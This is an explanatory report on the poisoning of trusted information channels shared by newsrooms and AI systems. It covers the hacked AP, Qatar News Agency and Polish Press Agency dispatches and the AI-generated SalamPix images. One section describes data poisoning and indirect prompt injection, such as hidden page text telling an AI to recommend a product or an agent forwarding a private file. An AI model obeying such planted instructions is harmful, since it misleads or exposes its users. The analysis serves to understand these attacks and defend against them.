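# Poisoning the information sources that newsrooms and AI agents both trust

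## How newsrooms and AI systems come to trust the same sources

A trusted channel is a source whose content other people pass on or act on with little checking. News agencies are the classic example. Broadcasters, encyclopedias, preprint servers (sites where scientists post papers before peer review) and the document collections that AI systems search serve other audiences in the same way. A person, newsroom or program that takes content from such a channel is a downstream reader. A false item that gets into the channel reaches these readers with the channel's credibility. That makes trusted channels attractive to anyone running an influence operation, a coordinated and usually concealed effort to shape what a public believes or does.

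AI companies have only recently become downstream readers of news agency copy. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, agreed in 2023 to license its archive to OpenAI, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). By November 2026, AP was describing its customers as "media outlets and, increasingly, technology companies" (AP, 2026). Newsrooms and chatbots now draw on some of the same copy, but they get it in different ways and have different chances of noticing a problem with it.

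### From an agency to its clients

News agencies collect text, photographs and video from around the world and sell them to newspapers and broadcasters, which use them in their own coverage. In *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) describe how this works at one customer, the German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW). Since the start of 2026, DW has received an average of 140,000 agency images a day, too many for any picture desk to examine one by one.

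An ordinary AP story shows how agency copy reaches other outlets. On 15 January 2025 AP reported that Google would bring AP's news into its chatbot, Gemini. The American public broadcaster PBS published the story on its site that afternoon as *Google signs deal with AP to deliver up-to-date news* (2025). The next day the Lincoln Daily News, a local paper, ran it as O'Brien's *Google signs deal with AP to deliver up-to-date news* (2025), with a first sentence that differs from the PBS version by one word. Neither outlet did anything wrong. Agencies sell ready-made copy, and a small paper would have little reason to subscribe if it had to report every story afresh.

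When an agency finds a mistake, it sends its clients a correction or, in serious cases, a kill notice ordering them to withdraw the item. Photo agencies sent kill notices in March 2026 over pictures from the Iranian supplier SalamPix, some of which were apparently AI-generated. Each client has to find and remove its own copies, and a website that copied the item from a client may never get the notice.

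### Agency privilege, and what a search tool has instead

The press laws of most German states require the press to check all news before publication for content, origin and truth, with the care that the circumstances demand. *Agenturprivileg*, or agency privilege, is an exception to this duty. As Hoene explains in *Publizistische Sorgfalt*, a chapter of a German press-law handbook, a newsroom may rely on a report from a recognised news agency without verifying it, unless the newsroom has a concrete reason for doubt. The courts reason that no newsroom could inform the public every day if it had to research each incoming report again.

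Agencies owe the same duty of care themselves, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has rejected the idea that they merely transport messages. They are therefore supposed to check their reports, and a person harmed by a false one may have a claim against the agency. The privilege covers only the truth of a report, so the newsroom must still decide for itself whether it may lawfully name the people involved. It also does not normally cover stories taken from other media since, as Hoene puts it, a false report does not become correct because another outlet has already published it.

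A 1977 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice shows how much depends on whether a news agency has vouched for material or merely received it. Universität Greifswald's *Allgemeine privat- und medienrechtliche Anforderungen* (2026), a set of lecture notes on media law, describes the case. A news magazine had based a cover story about the failed attempt to bring down Chancellor Willy Brandt on a telex from Switzerland, signed only "Gruß B." ("Regards, B."). The telex alleged that a named man had put up large sums to induce members of parliament to change sides. It had arrived at the German agency dpa, but the magazine did not know for certain who had sent it and had no evidence for its contents. The court found that the magazine had grossly breached its duty of care.

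Baig and Kietzmann describe the privilege as covering text, images and video, but Hoene writes that the Federal Court of Justice does not recognise it for photographs from picture agencies. The reasons given in the handbook mostly concern permission. A picture agency cannot know what caption or story a client will put beside a photograph, so the client has to look after the rights of the people in it. A faked war picture raises a different question, which is whether the client may assume that the photograph is genuine. According to the Universität Greifswald notes, media can test pictures for truth only within narrow limits.

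According to Hoene, the media often cannot expose a false story from a foreign intelligence service if it is subtle and concerns events out of public view. In that case, they do not breach their duty by spreading it. This is reasonable as law, but it only settles who is to blame and does not remove the false story from print.

AI search tools use a similar shortcut. A search engine ranks pages by how well they match the question and by signs of reputation, such as links from other sites, and the AI model then writes its answer from a few pages near the top. In both cases, trust in the source replaces a check of the item. But the news agency has a legal duty to check and can be liable when it fails, while the operator of a highly ranked site has made no commitment to the search tool's provider. A German editor must also stop relying on the agency once a concrete doubt arises, but a ranking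 formula has no equivalent rule unless someone adds one. German law generally doesn't accept repetition by other outlets as a substitute for research, but in a search tool repetition can raise a claim's ranking, because each repetition adds another page that matches the question.

Ranking works worst in a data void, a subject on which little reliable material exists. Whatever anyone has published there ranks first because nothing better is available.

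The legal duties differ too. Under Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act, digital intermediary services have no general obligation to monitor the information they transmit or store. The Universität Greifswald notes justify this by the enormous, constantly changing amount of information such services handle, but acknowledge that the result is a very diverse source of unclear reliability. A search engine that lists links fits the description of an intermediary service better than a chatbot that composes its own sentences. According to Hoene, journalists may use AI tools, but whoever publishes the result is responsible for its errors, so the newsroom has to check it. An editor therefore seems to be allowed to print an agency dispatch without checking it, but not a chatbot's paraphrase of the same dispatch.

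### Three routes into an AI system

AP's report of January 2025 could reach a chatbot's answer in three ways, and the report itself announced one of them.

With a licensed feed, a news agency delivers its copy directly to an AI company. Google's *Working with The Associated Press to provide fresh results* promises "a feed of real-time information" for the Gemini app. A day later, Mistral AI's *Purr-fectly informed* (2025) announced that the French company's assistant, Le Chat, would draw on the newswire of Agence France-Presse (AFP), some 2,300 stories a day in six languages. According to AFP's own account of the deal, published by the Nigerian site Legit.ng as *AFP strikes deal for France's Mistral AI to use news articles*, Le Chat answers from the same text news that AFP typically sends to paying clients in the media, government and business. In Australia, AAP supplies hundreds of outlets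 and also provides a real-time feed for Gemini.

Such agreements have multiplied. *Meta strikes multi-year AI deal with Reuters* (Fischer, 2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Reuters content would supply real-time answers in Meta's chatbot. On 30 November 2026, Apple announced that its voice assistant, Siri AI, would draw on past and real-time reporting from a range of publishers, including AP. Earlier that month, Anthropic's Claude answered election-night questions with polling data credited to AP, according to Ehsan, citing the trade magazine Adweek. *OpenAI strikes deal with the Associated Press* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that OpenAI has licensed AP's vote counts through the 2028 elections. The television networks CNN and Fox News also use AP's vote counts, so an error in them could appear on both networks and in ChatGPT, and a voter who compared the three would find the same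 wrong figure.

The second route is a web search run when a user asks a question. This requires no contract with AP, because PBS, the Lincoln Daily News and many other clients already publish the story on their sites. A search may return several copies of the same report, which a model or a hurried reader could treat as separate outlets confirming a fact. If those clients published a forged dispatch, its copies would also look like independent confirmation.

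Both of these routes usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents related to a question and the model writes an answer from them. The collection the system fetches from is its retrieval corpus. In a common design, software cuts every document into short passages beforehand and computes for each a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the software computes a list for it in the same way, picks the few passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from the question and those passages, without using the rest of the corpus. With a licensed feed, the corpus is a closed collection that an agency's editors have filled. With web search, it is in effect whatever anyone has put online and a search engine has indexed.

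The third way a source gets into an AI system is through training data, the text a model learns from before anyone uses it. Much of this text comes from large web crawls such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in many training sets. Some of it is licensed. Shopifreaks describes OpenAI's first agreement with AP as a two-year deal to use AP stories to help train its models. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next word of its training text well. A news story used in training leaves a trace in those numbers, generally without a label giving its source and date.

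The routes differ most in what happens after a mistake. A feed can carry a correction within minutes if the AI company's software acts on it. Web search depends on each client fixing its page and the search engine picking up the change. A trained model keeps what it learned until its developer retrains or replaces it, although a fresh search can sometimes supply a better answer in the meantime. When the agency withdraws a story, subscribing newsrooms get a kill notice, but people who have already received a chatbot answer based on it get no notice. Neither Google nor Mistral AI says in its announcement what happens to those answers.

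### What attackers plant, and how they get it in

Planted content contains either a false claim, such as a report that a general has died or a bank has failed, or an instruction for a machine. A false claim works if someone believes or repeats it, while a machine only has to carry out an instruction for it to work.

Data poisoning means planting documents in a training set or a retrieval corpus so that a model gives the outputs an attacker wants. The documents may simply make false claims, in which case the model is in much the same position as the editor of the Lincoln Daily News with a bad dispatch. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an AI system will read, so that the system follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a web page might use white text on a white background to tell any AI model to recommend a certain product. This can work because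 a language model receives its user's request and the fetched page as one run of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but nothing in the text enforces the difference.

The damage an instruction can do depends on what the system can do. A chatbot that only writes text can mislead its user. An AI agent, a language model that takes actions such as searching, reading pages, sending messages or running code, might forward a private file because a page it read contained an instruction to do so. A human editor who read the same instruction would find it odd and ignore it.

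Attackers can get either payload into a channel in three ways. They can break in, for example by stealing a password to an agency's publishing system, and send an item that looks exactly like the agency's own. They can submit material by the normal route and hope that reviewers accept it, which is how the SalamPix pictures travelled. Or they can publish in bulk on the open web, as the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites does, and wait for search engines and crawlers to pick it up. Better passwords do not stop a plausible photograph from a regular supplier, and bulk publishing does not depend on anyone being careless, because nobody has to approve what is published on the open web.

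### Five questions for every case

Hacked agencies, faked pictures and poisoned training sets have different victims and different experts, who seldom use the same vocabulary. Five questions make the cases comparable:

1. How did the content get in: by a break-in, by ordinary submission or by bulk publishing?
2. Did it carry a false claim or an instruction?
3. Who or what repeated it or acted on it?
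4. How soon did someone catch it?
5. What remained after the correction, whether on client sites, in search results or inside a trained model?

The third question needs the most care because writers on the subject often confuse four things: what an operator intended, what appeared in public, what AI systems repeated, and what effect on people anyone has measured. Each needs its own evidence. A leaked plan can show what an operator intended, and an archived page can show what appeared in public. To learn what chatbots repeat, researchers have to question them and count the answers, and the result can change with the wording of the question and the version of the model. Measuring the effect on people's beliefs requires studying the readers themselves, for example by surveying them or observing what they did next.

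## False dispatches from hacked news agencies

An attacker who breaks into a news agency can publish in its name without first fooling an editor. Hackers did this to the Associated Press in 2013, the Qatar News Agency in 2017 and the Polish Press Agency in 2024. Each time they planted a false claim rather than an instruction, and a denial followed within the hour. The AP claim moved the stock market for about ten minutes, and the Polish one no longer mattered by the end of the afternoon, but the Qatari one was the first event in what became a blockade of Qatar.

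### Associated Press, 23 April 2013

The hackers got in through AP's staff. Less than an hour before the attack, some employees received what an AP reporter called "an impressively disguised phishing email", according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. A phishing email tricks its reader into handing over a password or installing software that steals one. A password was enough to get into the account because Twitter was only beginning to offer two-factor authentication, which also requires a code from a device the account holder has. The Conversation called Twitter's delay in offering it "verging on negligent".

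The hackers took over AP's Twitter account but not its newswire. At 1:07:50 p.m. Washington time, they posted: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell from 14,697 to 14,554 in about two minutes, a loss of 143 points, or 1 percent. Oil also fell, while gold and US government bonds, which investors buy when they are frightened, rose. AP gave these figures in its reconstruction of the episode, *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

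AP disclosed the breach within ten minutes, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Its press office used another account to post "That is a bogus @ap tweet", as quoted in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *So your Twitter is hacked* (2013). AP's White House reporter also told the journalists gathering for the daily briefing about the breach, and the president's spokesman confirmed there that Obama was fine. By 1:18 the Dow had recovered its whole loss. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, when prices had already recovered. The denial, rather than the suspension, seems to have ended the panic.

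AP wrote that investors unloaded $134 billion worth of stocks, but it was probably describing a drop in paper value rather than actual sales. Its figure is very close to the $136.5 billion that Karppi and Crawford, in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, give for the fall in the value of the S&P 500, a broader index. Anyone who held their shares from 1:07 to 1:18 lost nothing. The people who lost money were those who sold in between, and nobody has established who they were.

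The Syrian Electronic Army, a group supporting the Syrian government, claimed responsibility the same day. In 2016 American prosecutors unsealed charges against three of its current or former members. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* lists the White House tweet among the alleged acts of a conspiracy charged against two of them. Prosecutors believed both men were in Syria, so no court had tested the allegation. It is unclear whether the hackers meant to move markets. Some experts told AP that the wording seemed designed for computers to pick up, while an article in The Conversation said the crash was probably an unforeseen side effect. The charges include extortion of online businesses, but the department's announcement mentions no profit from trading on the hoax.

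### Did programs or people sell?

Both traders and trading programs read the tweet. By 2013, computers on Wall Street had been processing news for years, and Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold news in a form that trading programs could use. In one common method, the software gives individual words positive or negative scores and adds them up to judge whether the news is good or bad for a company or the market. The Thomson Reuters service scanned 50,000 news sources and 4 million social media sites. It identified who did what, where, when and why, turned this information into code and sent it to clients in less than a thousandth of a second. Each investment fund decided how much weight to give particular words and sources. Another company, Streambase, had let its clients feed tweets into their trading programs since 2009.

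So a program could have sold on the tweet alone, and several people in the industry thought this had happened. Joe Saluzzi, a trader and critic of high-speed trading, told AP that humans would not have reacted this way, and the founder of an online brokerage said the selling was too fast for humans. Rich Brown, who ran the Thomson Reuters service, said that "explosions" or "Obama" alone would not have triggered sales, but that adding "White House" made a combination any computer would detect. Adam Sussman, a market researcher, argued that professional investors would have looked for a second source before selling anything substantial.

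The best evidence on the other side comes from Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex, who told Fortune that high-speed traders first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading programs respond within milliseconds, and most of those that read news respond only to particular events, such as the monthly jobs figures. Hunsader therefore thought that people made the first sales and that the programs, built to follow the market, then sold too. The programs may already have detected the bad news, making them more likely to sell. Brown's own service left Twitter out of its feeds because tweets contained too much noise and too little context.

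Hunsader's version fits the 15-second gap better than the idea that machines read the tweet and sold at once, but it doesn't settle the matter, since a program that waited for retweets to accumulate would also have been slow. Karppi and Crawford point out that causal claims are difficult because the event was so fast and the algorithms are secret. The evidence supports the claim that programs made the fall faster and deeper, which they could do by copying other sellers without interpreting the tweet. All of this evidence concerns the market as it was in 2013.

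A careful human reader had some grounds for suspicion. The Conversation noted that the capital letter in "Explosions" and the use of Obama's first name departed from AP's normal style, and no other news organisation had the story. But the opportunity to trade ends before a reader can finish checking. A trader who always waited for confirmation would have avoided a mistake on 23 April but would also have acted late on every genuine AP scoop.

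### Qatar News Agency, 24 May 2017

The hackers of the Qatar News Agency (QNA), the state news agency, spent five weeks preparing. Qatar's interior ministry later set out its findings on the break-in, which appeared in The Peninsula's *How QNA website was hacked* (2017):

- On 19 April a hacker entered QNA's network through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location, and scanned the website for weaknesses.
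- On 22 April the hacker used one of them to install malicious software. The hacker also passed the weakness on over Skype to someone who then connected from one of the countries that later blockaded Qatar.
- On 28 April the hackers collected the email addresses and passwords of all QNA employees.
- On 20 May they checked that their software still worked.
- At 11:45 p.m. on 23 May the attack began.
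- At 12:13 a.m. on 24 May the false report appeared on QNA's site.
- At 3 a.m. QNA regained control of the site, and at 7 p.m. it recovered the last of its social media accounts.

With those passwords, the hackers could post stories in QNA's editorial system as its journalists did. Their story was about a real military graduation ceremony, which Qatar's Emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, had attended the day before. It falsely reported that he had called Iran an "Islamic power", described relations with Israel as "good" and spoken of tensions with President Trump, who had just met Gulf leaders in Saudi Arabia to unite them against Iran. According to Doha News, QNA's genuine story about the ceremony contained none of these remarks. The hackers also used QNA's Twitter account to announce, in the foreign minister's name, that Gulf ambassadors had 24 hours to leave Qatar.

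Witnesses confirmed that the Emir had made no such speech. But the quotations were well chosen, because they resembled what Qatar's neighbours already suspected its government thought. Al-bab, a website about Arab politics, wrote in *Gulf rumpus as Qatar says report of emir's speech was faked* (2017) that it would not be very surprising if the words reflected the Emir's private view.

Qatar's government says it sent a denial to all regional broadcasters and media outlets within 45 minutes, or by about 1 a.m. The hackers still controlled the agency's accounts and kept using them. The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that the same false quotations ran later that morning in a ticker under a video of the ceremony on QNA's YouTube channel.

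Media in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) kept reporting the speech as real after Qatar denied it. The Saudi-owned channel Al Arabiya quoted the speech on its website without mentioning that Qatar disputed it. The same story reported that Qatar denied recalling its ambassadors, so the channel had evidently seen some of the Qatari statements. Sky News Arabia, in the UAE, invited viewers to watch a video of the Emir's speech, but the video showed him at the ceremony, not speaking, while a narrator described the alleged remarks. On Wednesday afternoon, more than twelve hours after the fake appeared, it was still Al Arabiya's top story, according to The New Arab's *Sky News Arabia leads 'fake news' campaign targeting Qatar*, and the official Saudi and Emirati news agencies had not taken down their reports either.

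Al Arabiya also ran a story titled "Proof that Qatar News Agency was not hacked". According to The Jordan Times's summary, the proof was that the statement had also appeared on Qatari state television and QNA's Instagram account. Qatar said that hackers had got into these too. An attacker who controls several of an organisation's accounts can make it look as if several sources confirm a single lie.

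On the same day, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain blocked at least eight Qatari-funded news websites, including those of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Saudi Arabia, UAE, Bahrain block Qatari news websites* (2017). On 5 June, those three countries and Egypt cut diplomatic and trade ties with Qatar. The Saudi-led group closed its borders to Qatari traffic and ordered Qatari nationals to leave.

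### Who hacked the Qatar News Agency?

CNN reported on 6 June that American investigators believed Russian hackers had planted the story, a report that Snopes summarised. Russia denied it. But on 16 July the Washington Post reported that, according to unnamed US intelligence officials, newly analysed intelligence showed senior members of the UAE government had discussed the plan and its implementation on 23 May, the day before the fake appeared. The officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid someone else to do it.

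The UAE's ambassador in Washington replied that the country "had no role whatsoever". DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017) reported that its foreign affairs minister, Anwar Gargash, also called the Post's story untrue. A few days later, Qatar's investigators announced that the hack "originated from the UAE", Bukhari and Ataullah reported in The Peninsula. The investigators cited internet addresses they had traced to the blockading countries.

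The Russian and Emirati theories are compatible, because a government can hire foreign hackers. The intelligence officials left that possibility open but did not say it had happened. The hackers had already been inside QNA for a month by 23 May, so a discussion that day can't have been the start of the plan, though it could have been the decision to go ahead.

The public evidence is weaker than either side's confidence suggests. The US officials spoke anonymously, and the CIA and FBI declined to comment. Internet addresses are weak evidence by themselves, especially when investigators say the intruder used a VPN. Ünver (2017), in *Can Fake News Lead to War*, warns that hackers can also plant Russian or Chinese traces in their code to mislead investigators. Qatar's most interesting claim, made in the Government Communications Office's *Statement by GCO Director in response to NBC News*, is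 that visits to QNA's website from the UAE spiked in the hour before the hack, as though people there were waiting for the story. That would be hard to explain innocently, but the logs are Qatar's own, and Qatar is a party to the dispute.

### Was the fake a cause or a pretext?

Journalists often wrote that the false quotations "sparked" the crisis. Jones (2019), in *Propaganda, Fake News, and Fake Trends*, calls them "a convenient pretext on which to hang tensions". Jones uses a distinction between orchestrated pretexts, which someone creates as an excuse for aggression, and pretexts of convenience, which are events that arise on their own and that a government uses to push through a policy it had already prepared.

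The quarrel was older than the hack. In 2013 Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had accused Qatar of sheltering their dissidents, backing the Muslim Brotherhood and using its state-funded media to destabilise its neighbours. *Gulf rift reopens as Qatar decries fake comments by emir* (El Dahan and Maclean, 2017), a Reuters report, recalls that relations broke down for eight months in 2014. Leaked emails showed the UAE's ambassador in Washington campaigning against Qatar for a year before the blockade. One sample of tweets in Jones's study, under the hashtag "Qatar is the bankroller of terror", dates from 20 May 2017, four days before the fake dispatch. The Financial Times reported that a ransom of up to $1 billion, which Qatar had paid in April to free hostages in Iraq, finally provoked the neighbours. Qatar says it paid money only to the Iraqi government.

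If the blockading governments had been deceived, the correction should have made some difference to them. In the twelve days between the denial and the blockade, Qatar called in the FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency to help investigate, but there is no sign that the four governments waited for the results. Their later demands also suggest that they were not deceived. One of the 13 demands they made in June was to close Al Jazeera, which matches the complaints of 2013 but has nothing to do with the invented speech. Qatar's Government Communications Office nonetheless maintains that the fake quotations supplied the material for the demands.

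The sanctions addressed years of Qatari policy, and a government that held those grievances did not need the speech to be real to impose them. Still, some officials may have believed that the Emir had made the remarks and then regretted them. "We were hacked" is a common and convenient excuse, and as Jones concedes, analysts outside Qatar had understandable reasons to doubt it. A commentator in the UAE-based newspaper The National called the claim "far-fetched".

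The fake therefore looks like a pretext. It probably influenced when the crisis began and how the four governments presented it at home, but they would likely have found another pretext without it. Whether they created this one or used one that someone else had created depends on who was behind the hack. If the US officials were right about the UAE, at least one government helped write the speech and then professed outrage at it.

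Its effect on ordinary people is unknown. Nobody appears to have surveyed Saudis or Emiratis about whether they believed the speech or changed their minds about Qatar because of it. Ünver counted 54,508 uses of the hashtag "Cut Relations with Qatar" between 2 and 7 June, against 11,356 for one opposing a boycott, but these numbers measure posts rather than people's opinions. Ünver also cites Jones's estimate that about 20 percent of the accounts posting anti-Qatar hashtags were bots, programs that post automatically.

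A smaller episode in the same dispute shows that an attacker can reach a news agency's clients without hacking the agency. On 15 July 2017 Reuters reported that six Arab countries had written to FIFA, football's governing body, asking it to strip Qatar of the 2022 World Cup. Its source was an interview on a newly registered imitation of the Swiss website The Local. According to al-bab's *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'* (2017), Reuters warned in the dispatch that it had not seen the letter and that FIFA had not confirmed it. Many clients ran the story anyway, and Reuters withdrew it after FIFA denied receiving any such letter.

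### Polish Press Agency, 31 May 2024

The Polish Press Agency (PAP) is Poland's state-owned news agency. "Everyone uses PAP," said Krzysztof Gawkowski, the country's digital affairs minister. At 2.00 p.m. on Friday 31 May 2024, nine days before Poland voted in the European Parliament election, a dispatch in PAP's service announced a partial mobilisation from 1 July. It claimed that the state would call up 200,000 civilians and former soldiers and send them all to Ukraine. PAP withdrew the dispatch, then withdrew it again after it reappeared at 2.20 (times from Notes from Poland, 2024).

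Sources disagree about how long the first dispatch stayed up. TVP World's *Poland's press agency targeted by hackers, all points to Russia* gives two minutes, while the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian hack leads to false news agency story about Polish mobilization* (2024) gives eight. PAP says only that it annulled the reports immediately. None of them explains how it measured the time, and PAP may not have notified clients and deleted the web page at the same moment. PAP reacted quickly by all these accounts, but it did not shut the hackers out in time to stop them from publishing the same text again twenty minutes after the first attempt.

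The hackers had prepared this attack too. Gawkowski told PAP (2024) the next day that they had infected an employee's device with password-stealing malware and then used the employee's account to publish. He said the operation had taken "a longer period of time" to plan and carry out.

Fifteen minutes after the first dispatch, and before the second appeared, the prime minister's chief of staff called the story untrue on X. PAP announced that its staff had neither written nor sent the reports. Gawkowski spoke of a cyberattack and planned disinformation, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed Russia and linked the attack to the election. Bloomberg Law's *Poland Suspects Russia Behind False PAP Story on Mobilization* (2024) shows that international news wires were reporting the hack itself by 3.26 p.m. local time.

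The fake was somewhat plausible, because that same week the Polish foreign minister had said that the government "should not rule out" sending troops to Ukraine. The text also named professions whose members would have to serve. In *Fałszywa depesza Polskiej Agencji Prasowej* ("False dispatch of the Polish Press Agency"), from the Polish broadcaster TVP Info, experts pointed out that the text fitted a long-running theme of Russian propaganda, in which the West is pushing Poland into the war. One of them, Agnieszka Legucka, compared it with a recent fake website for the EU's mission in Kyiv that announced plans to deport and mobilise more than 800,000 Ukrainians living abroad.

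Three days later TVP World reported that the first evidence confirmed the work of Russian hackers, but it quoted Gawkowski as saying only that data from the servers confirmed a planned attack, which is not evidence of who planned it. Prosecutors then opened an investigation into disinformation on behalf of foreign intelligence, an offence that carries at least eight years in prison, and assigned the case to Poland's Internal Security Agency. Russia's embassy in Warsaw told Reuters it knew nothing about the attack and would not comment, according to The Record's *Poland to probe Russia-linked cyberattack on state news agency*. The investigators do not appear to have published any findings since. Russian responsibility is plausible, but the case for it rests on officials' statements and on who would have benefited from the fake dispatch.

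Some copies remained after the withdrawal. BECID, a Baltic centre that studies disinformation, checked a social media post that treated the mobilisation as real and speculated about Tusk's motives. Legucka had warned that forged items can keep circulating as screenshots, which no agency can withdraw.

### A forged letter with more than one source

Attackers in Poland had tried a more elaborate method four years earlier, in April 2020. They broke into the website of the War Studies University, a military academy in Warsaw, and replaced an existing article with a letter in the name of its commander that called on Polish soldiers to rebel against American "occupation".

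A military academy's website has few readers, so the attackers spread the letter themselves. They emailed Polish and international institutions, including NATO agencies, from the addresses of a former member of parliament and an American journalist, both probably hijacked, and asked for comment on the commander's views. A reply would have helped turn the letter into news. An English-language site with a record of spreading Russian disinformation ran an article about it. The attackers also overwrote old articles on three Polish news sites with a piece describing the letter. The Polish government's *Atak dezinformacyjny na Polskę* (2020) ("Disinformation attack on Poland") describes these steps and calls the operation consistent with Russian methods, but does not name a culprit.

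A reader who searched for the letter would have found the university's own page and several news reports that seemed to confirm it. The fake PAP dispatch had no other source to support it once PAP disowned it.

### Why the Polish fake died and the Qatari one did not

Speed can't be the whole explanation, although Gawkowski, the Polish minister, offered it on Polish radio when he praised the services for "reacting within minutes". Qatar issued its denial after 45 minutes, which is slow for a stock market but fast for a diplomatic crisis that unfolded over twelve days. Al Arabiya still had the false speech as its top story long after its staff could have read the denial.

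Control of the channel mattered more. PAP kept control of its service and could annul the dispatches there, so the correction reached clients through the same channel as the fakes. QNA lost control of its website and social media accounts, and the site was inaccessible throughout the day. Qatar's government had to issue its denial elsewhere while official accounts were still repeating the quotations. An outsider checking QNA's channels that morning would have found more evidence for the speech than against it.

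The Polish claim was also easier to check than the Qatari one. A mobilisation of 200,000 people needs orders, officials and call-up papers, and a Polish journalist could phone the defence ministry. A speech needs none of that administration. People who had attended the ceremony knew the truth, but foreign newsrooms had to choose between QNA's report and the denial of a government that would have had every reason to disown the remarks if they had been real.

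But the biggest difference was what the downstream readers wanted. No important group in Poland gained from insisting that the mobilisation was real. The opposition party Law and Justice was on terrible terms with the government, which had taken over the state media, including PAP, a few months earlier. Its leader used the incident to accuse the government of wrecking the country's information institutions, an attack that only makes sense if the dispatch was false. In the Gulf, the governments with the most influence over Saudi and Emirati newsrooms wanted the speech to be true, or at least wanted people to believe it.

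Qatar's Government Communications Office says that media everywhere acknowledged the denial promptly, except in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. "Everywhere" is surely an exaggeration, but independent reports confirm the exception. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the fake, the denial and the delay between them were the same for all outlets.

Ünver attributes the Gulf crisis to weak fact-checking under authoritarian rule, where censorship leaves few people able to challenge a false story. This partly fits the contrast with Poland, but it also suggests that the Saudi and Emirati outlets were fooled and would have dropped the story if they had known it was fake. Al Arabiya knew of the denial and published an article to rebut it. Faster verification would have done little to sway an editor who had already reached a conclusion.

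### Has an AI system repeated a hacked dispatch?

No AI system is known to have repeated a false dispatch in any of these cases. The attacks on AP and QNA came years before chatbots could search the web. Some could by May 2024, when PAP was hacked, but press coverage of that hack doesn't mention any chatbot repeating the mobilisation story, or anyone asking one about it. A chatbot might have repeated the story to a few users that afternoon without anyone else noticing.

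The nearest precedent is the trading programs of 2013, which show that a false item can set off automated actions before a person has finished reading it, even when the programs only react to one another. An AI assistant with a licensed agency feed could now receive a forged dispatch as soon as any newsroom does. Digitally signing each item would not stop a forgery, because a hacked agency's system would sign it along with everything else. The assistant would have to act on the agency's withdrawal. In the Polish case it would have had to do so twice, because after deleting the dispatch some time after 2.00, it would have received the same text again at 2.20.

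## Fake pictures and press releases accepted by agencies

Fake pictures and press releases can reach newsrooms through ordinary distribution channels, without a stolen password. SalamPix, an Iranian picture agency, supplied the established French photo agency Abaca Press, which passed its pictures on to larger agencies across Europe. In early 2026, as protests and then war raised demand for pictures from Iran, AI-generated and altered images travelled this way to RTL Nieuws in the Netherlands and to Der Spiegel and DW in Germany. The oldest SalamPix fake that DW has found supposedly shows a protest in November 2022, more than three years before anyone raised the alarm. In September 2021, somebody used a press-release service to announce falsely that the American retailer Walmart would accept the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Walmart disowned the story the same morning.

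### How the SalamPix pictures travelled

At least some of the pictures came from the Iranian military. A photographer in Iran admitted taking images from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic regime, and adding them to the agency's system without labelling them, according to The Decoder's summary of a Der Spiegel investigation, *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*. SalamPix supplied its pictures to Abaca, which had been distributing them since at least June 2025. A photograph of a state funeral in Tehran that month, on the picture site ImageLink Global, is credited to "SalamPix/ABACAPRESS.COM".

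Abaca supplied ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, and three German picture agencies: dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago Images. RTL Nieuws took three of the fakes from ANP and used them on its website and in its app. Der Spiegel got its SalamPix pictures through the three German agencies. DW published some too, as did at least eight other German outlets, including the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the public broadcaster WDR.

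SalamPix relied on its photographer, Abaca on SalamPix, the four larger agencies on Abaca, and the newsrooms on those agencies. Kaptur, a site about the photography business, explains that agencies vet a supplier once, when they take it on, and then treat everything it sends as verified. ANP handles about 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies, so it can't examine each one.

Kaptur says that a fake has to defeat every checkpoint in this chain, but the checkpoints give their full protection only if they are independent. Suppose four companies in a row each examine a picture, and each independently catches half of all fakes. Only one fake in sixteen would get past all four. If only the first company examines the picture and the other three rely on its judgment, half of the fakes get through, however long the chain is.

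dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago got the same picture from a common supplier, so finding it at all three didn't confirm it, just as several copies of a wire story don't confirm the story. An editor could have seen this from the credit line, which names SalamPix and Abaca, but had little reason to distrust either before March 2026.

Kaptur estimates that the chain works for about 99.9 percent of images. It gives no source for the figure, and nobody could measure it without checking the pictures that agencies leave unchecked. Even if the estimate is right, the chain would fail for about 140 of the 140,000 images DW receives each day.

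That volume is a better excuse for the agencies than for the newsrooms. If DW spent one minute on every incoming picture, it would need almost 300 people working eight-hour shifts. But it publishes only a small fraction of what it receives, and an editor has usually looked at a picture before choosing it. Checking only the chosen pictures would take far less work, although it would still be hard when news is breaking and editors want a picture within minutes.

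### How ANP and its clients found the fakes

The Belgian agency Belga was the first to warn ANP that it had doubts about the SalamPix material. ANP then examined the pictures and their metadata, the information stored in an image file, such as the camera, date and later edits. It found several signs that pictures were not authentic and, in early March, removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs from its database.

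ANP suspected that some of the 1,000 pictures were manipulated, and removed the rest because they came from the same supplier. Newsrooms have publicly described far fewer fakes. RTL reported three, DW showed three examples, and a forensic company working for Der Spiegel found problems with four. Some of these may be the same pictures.

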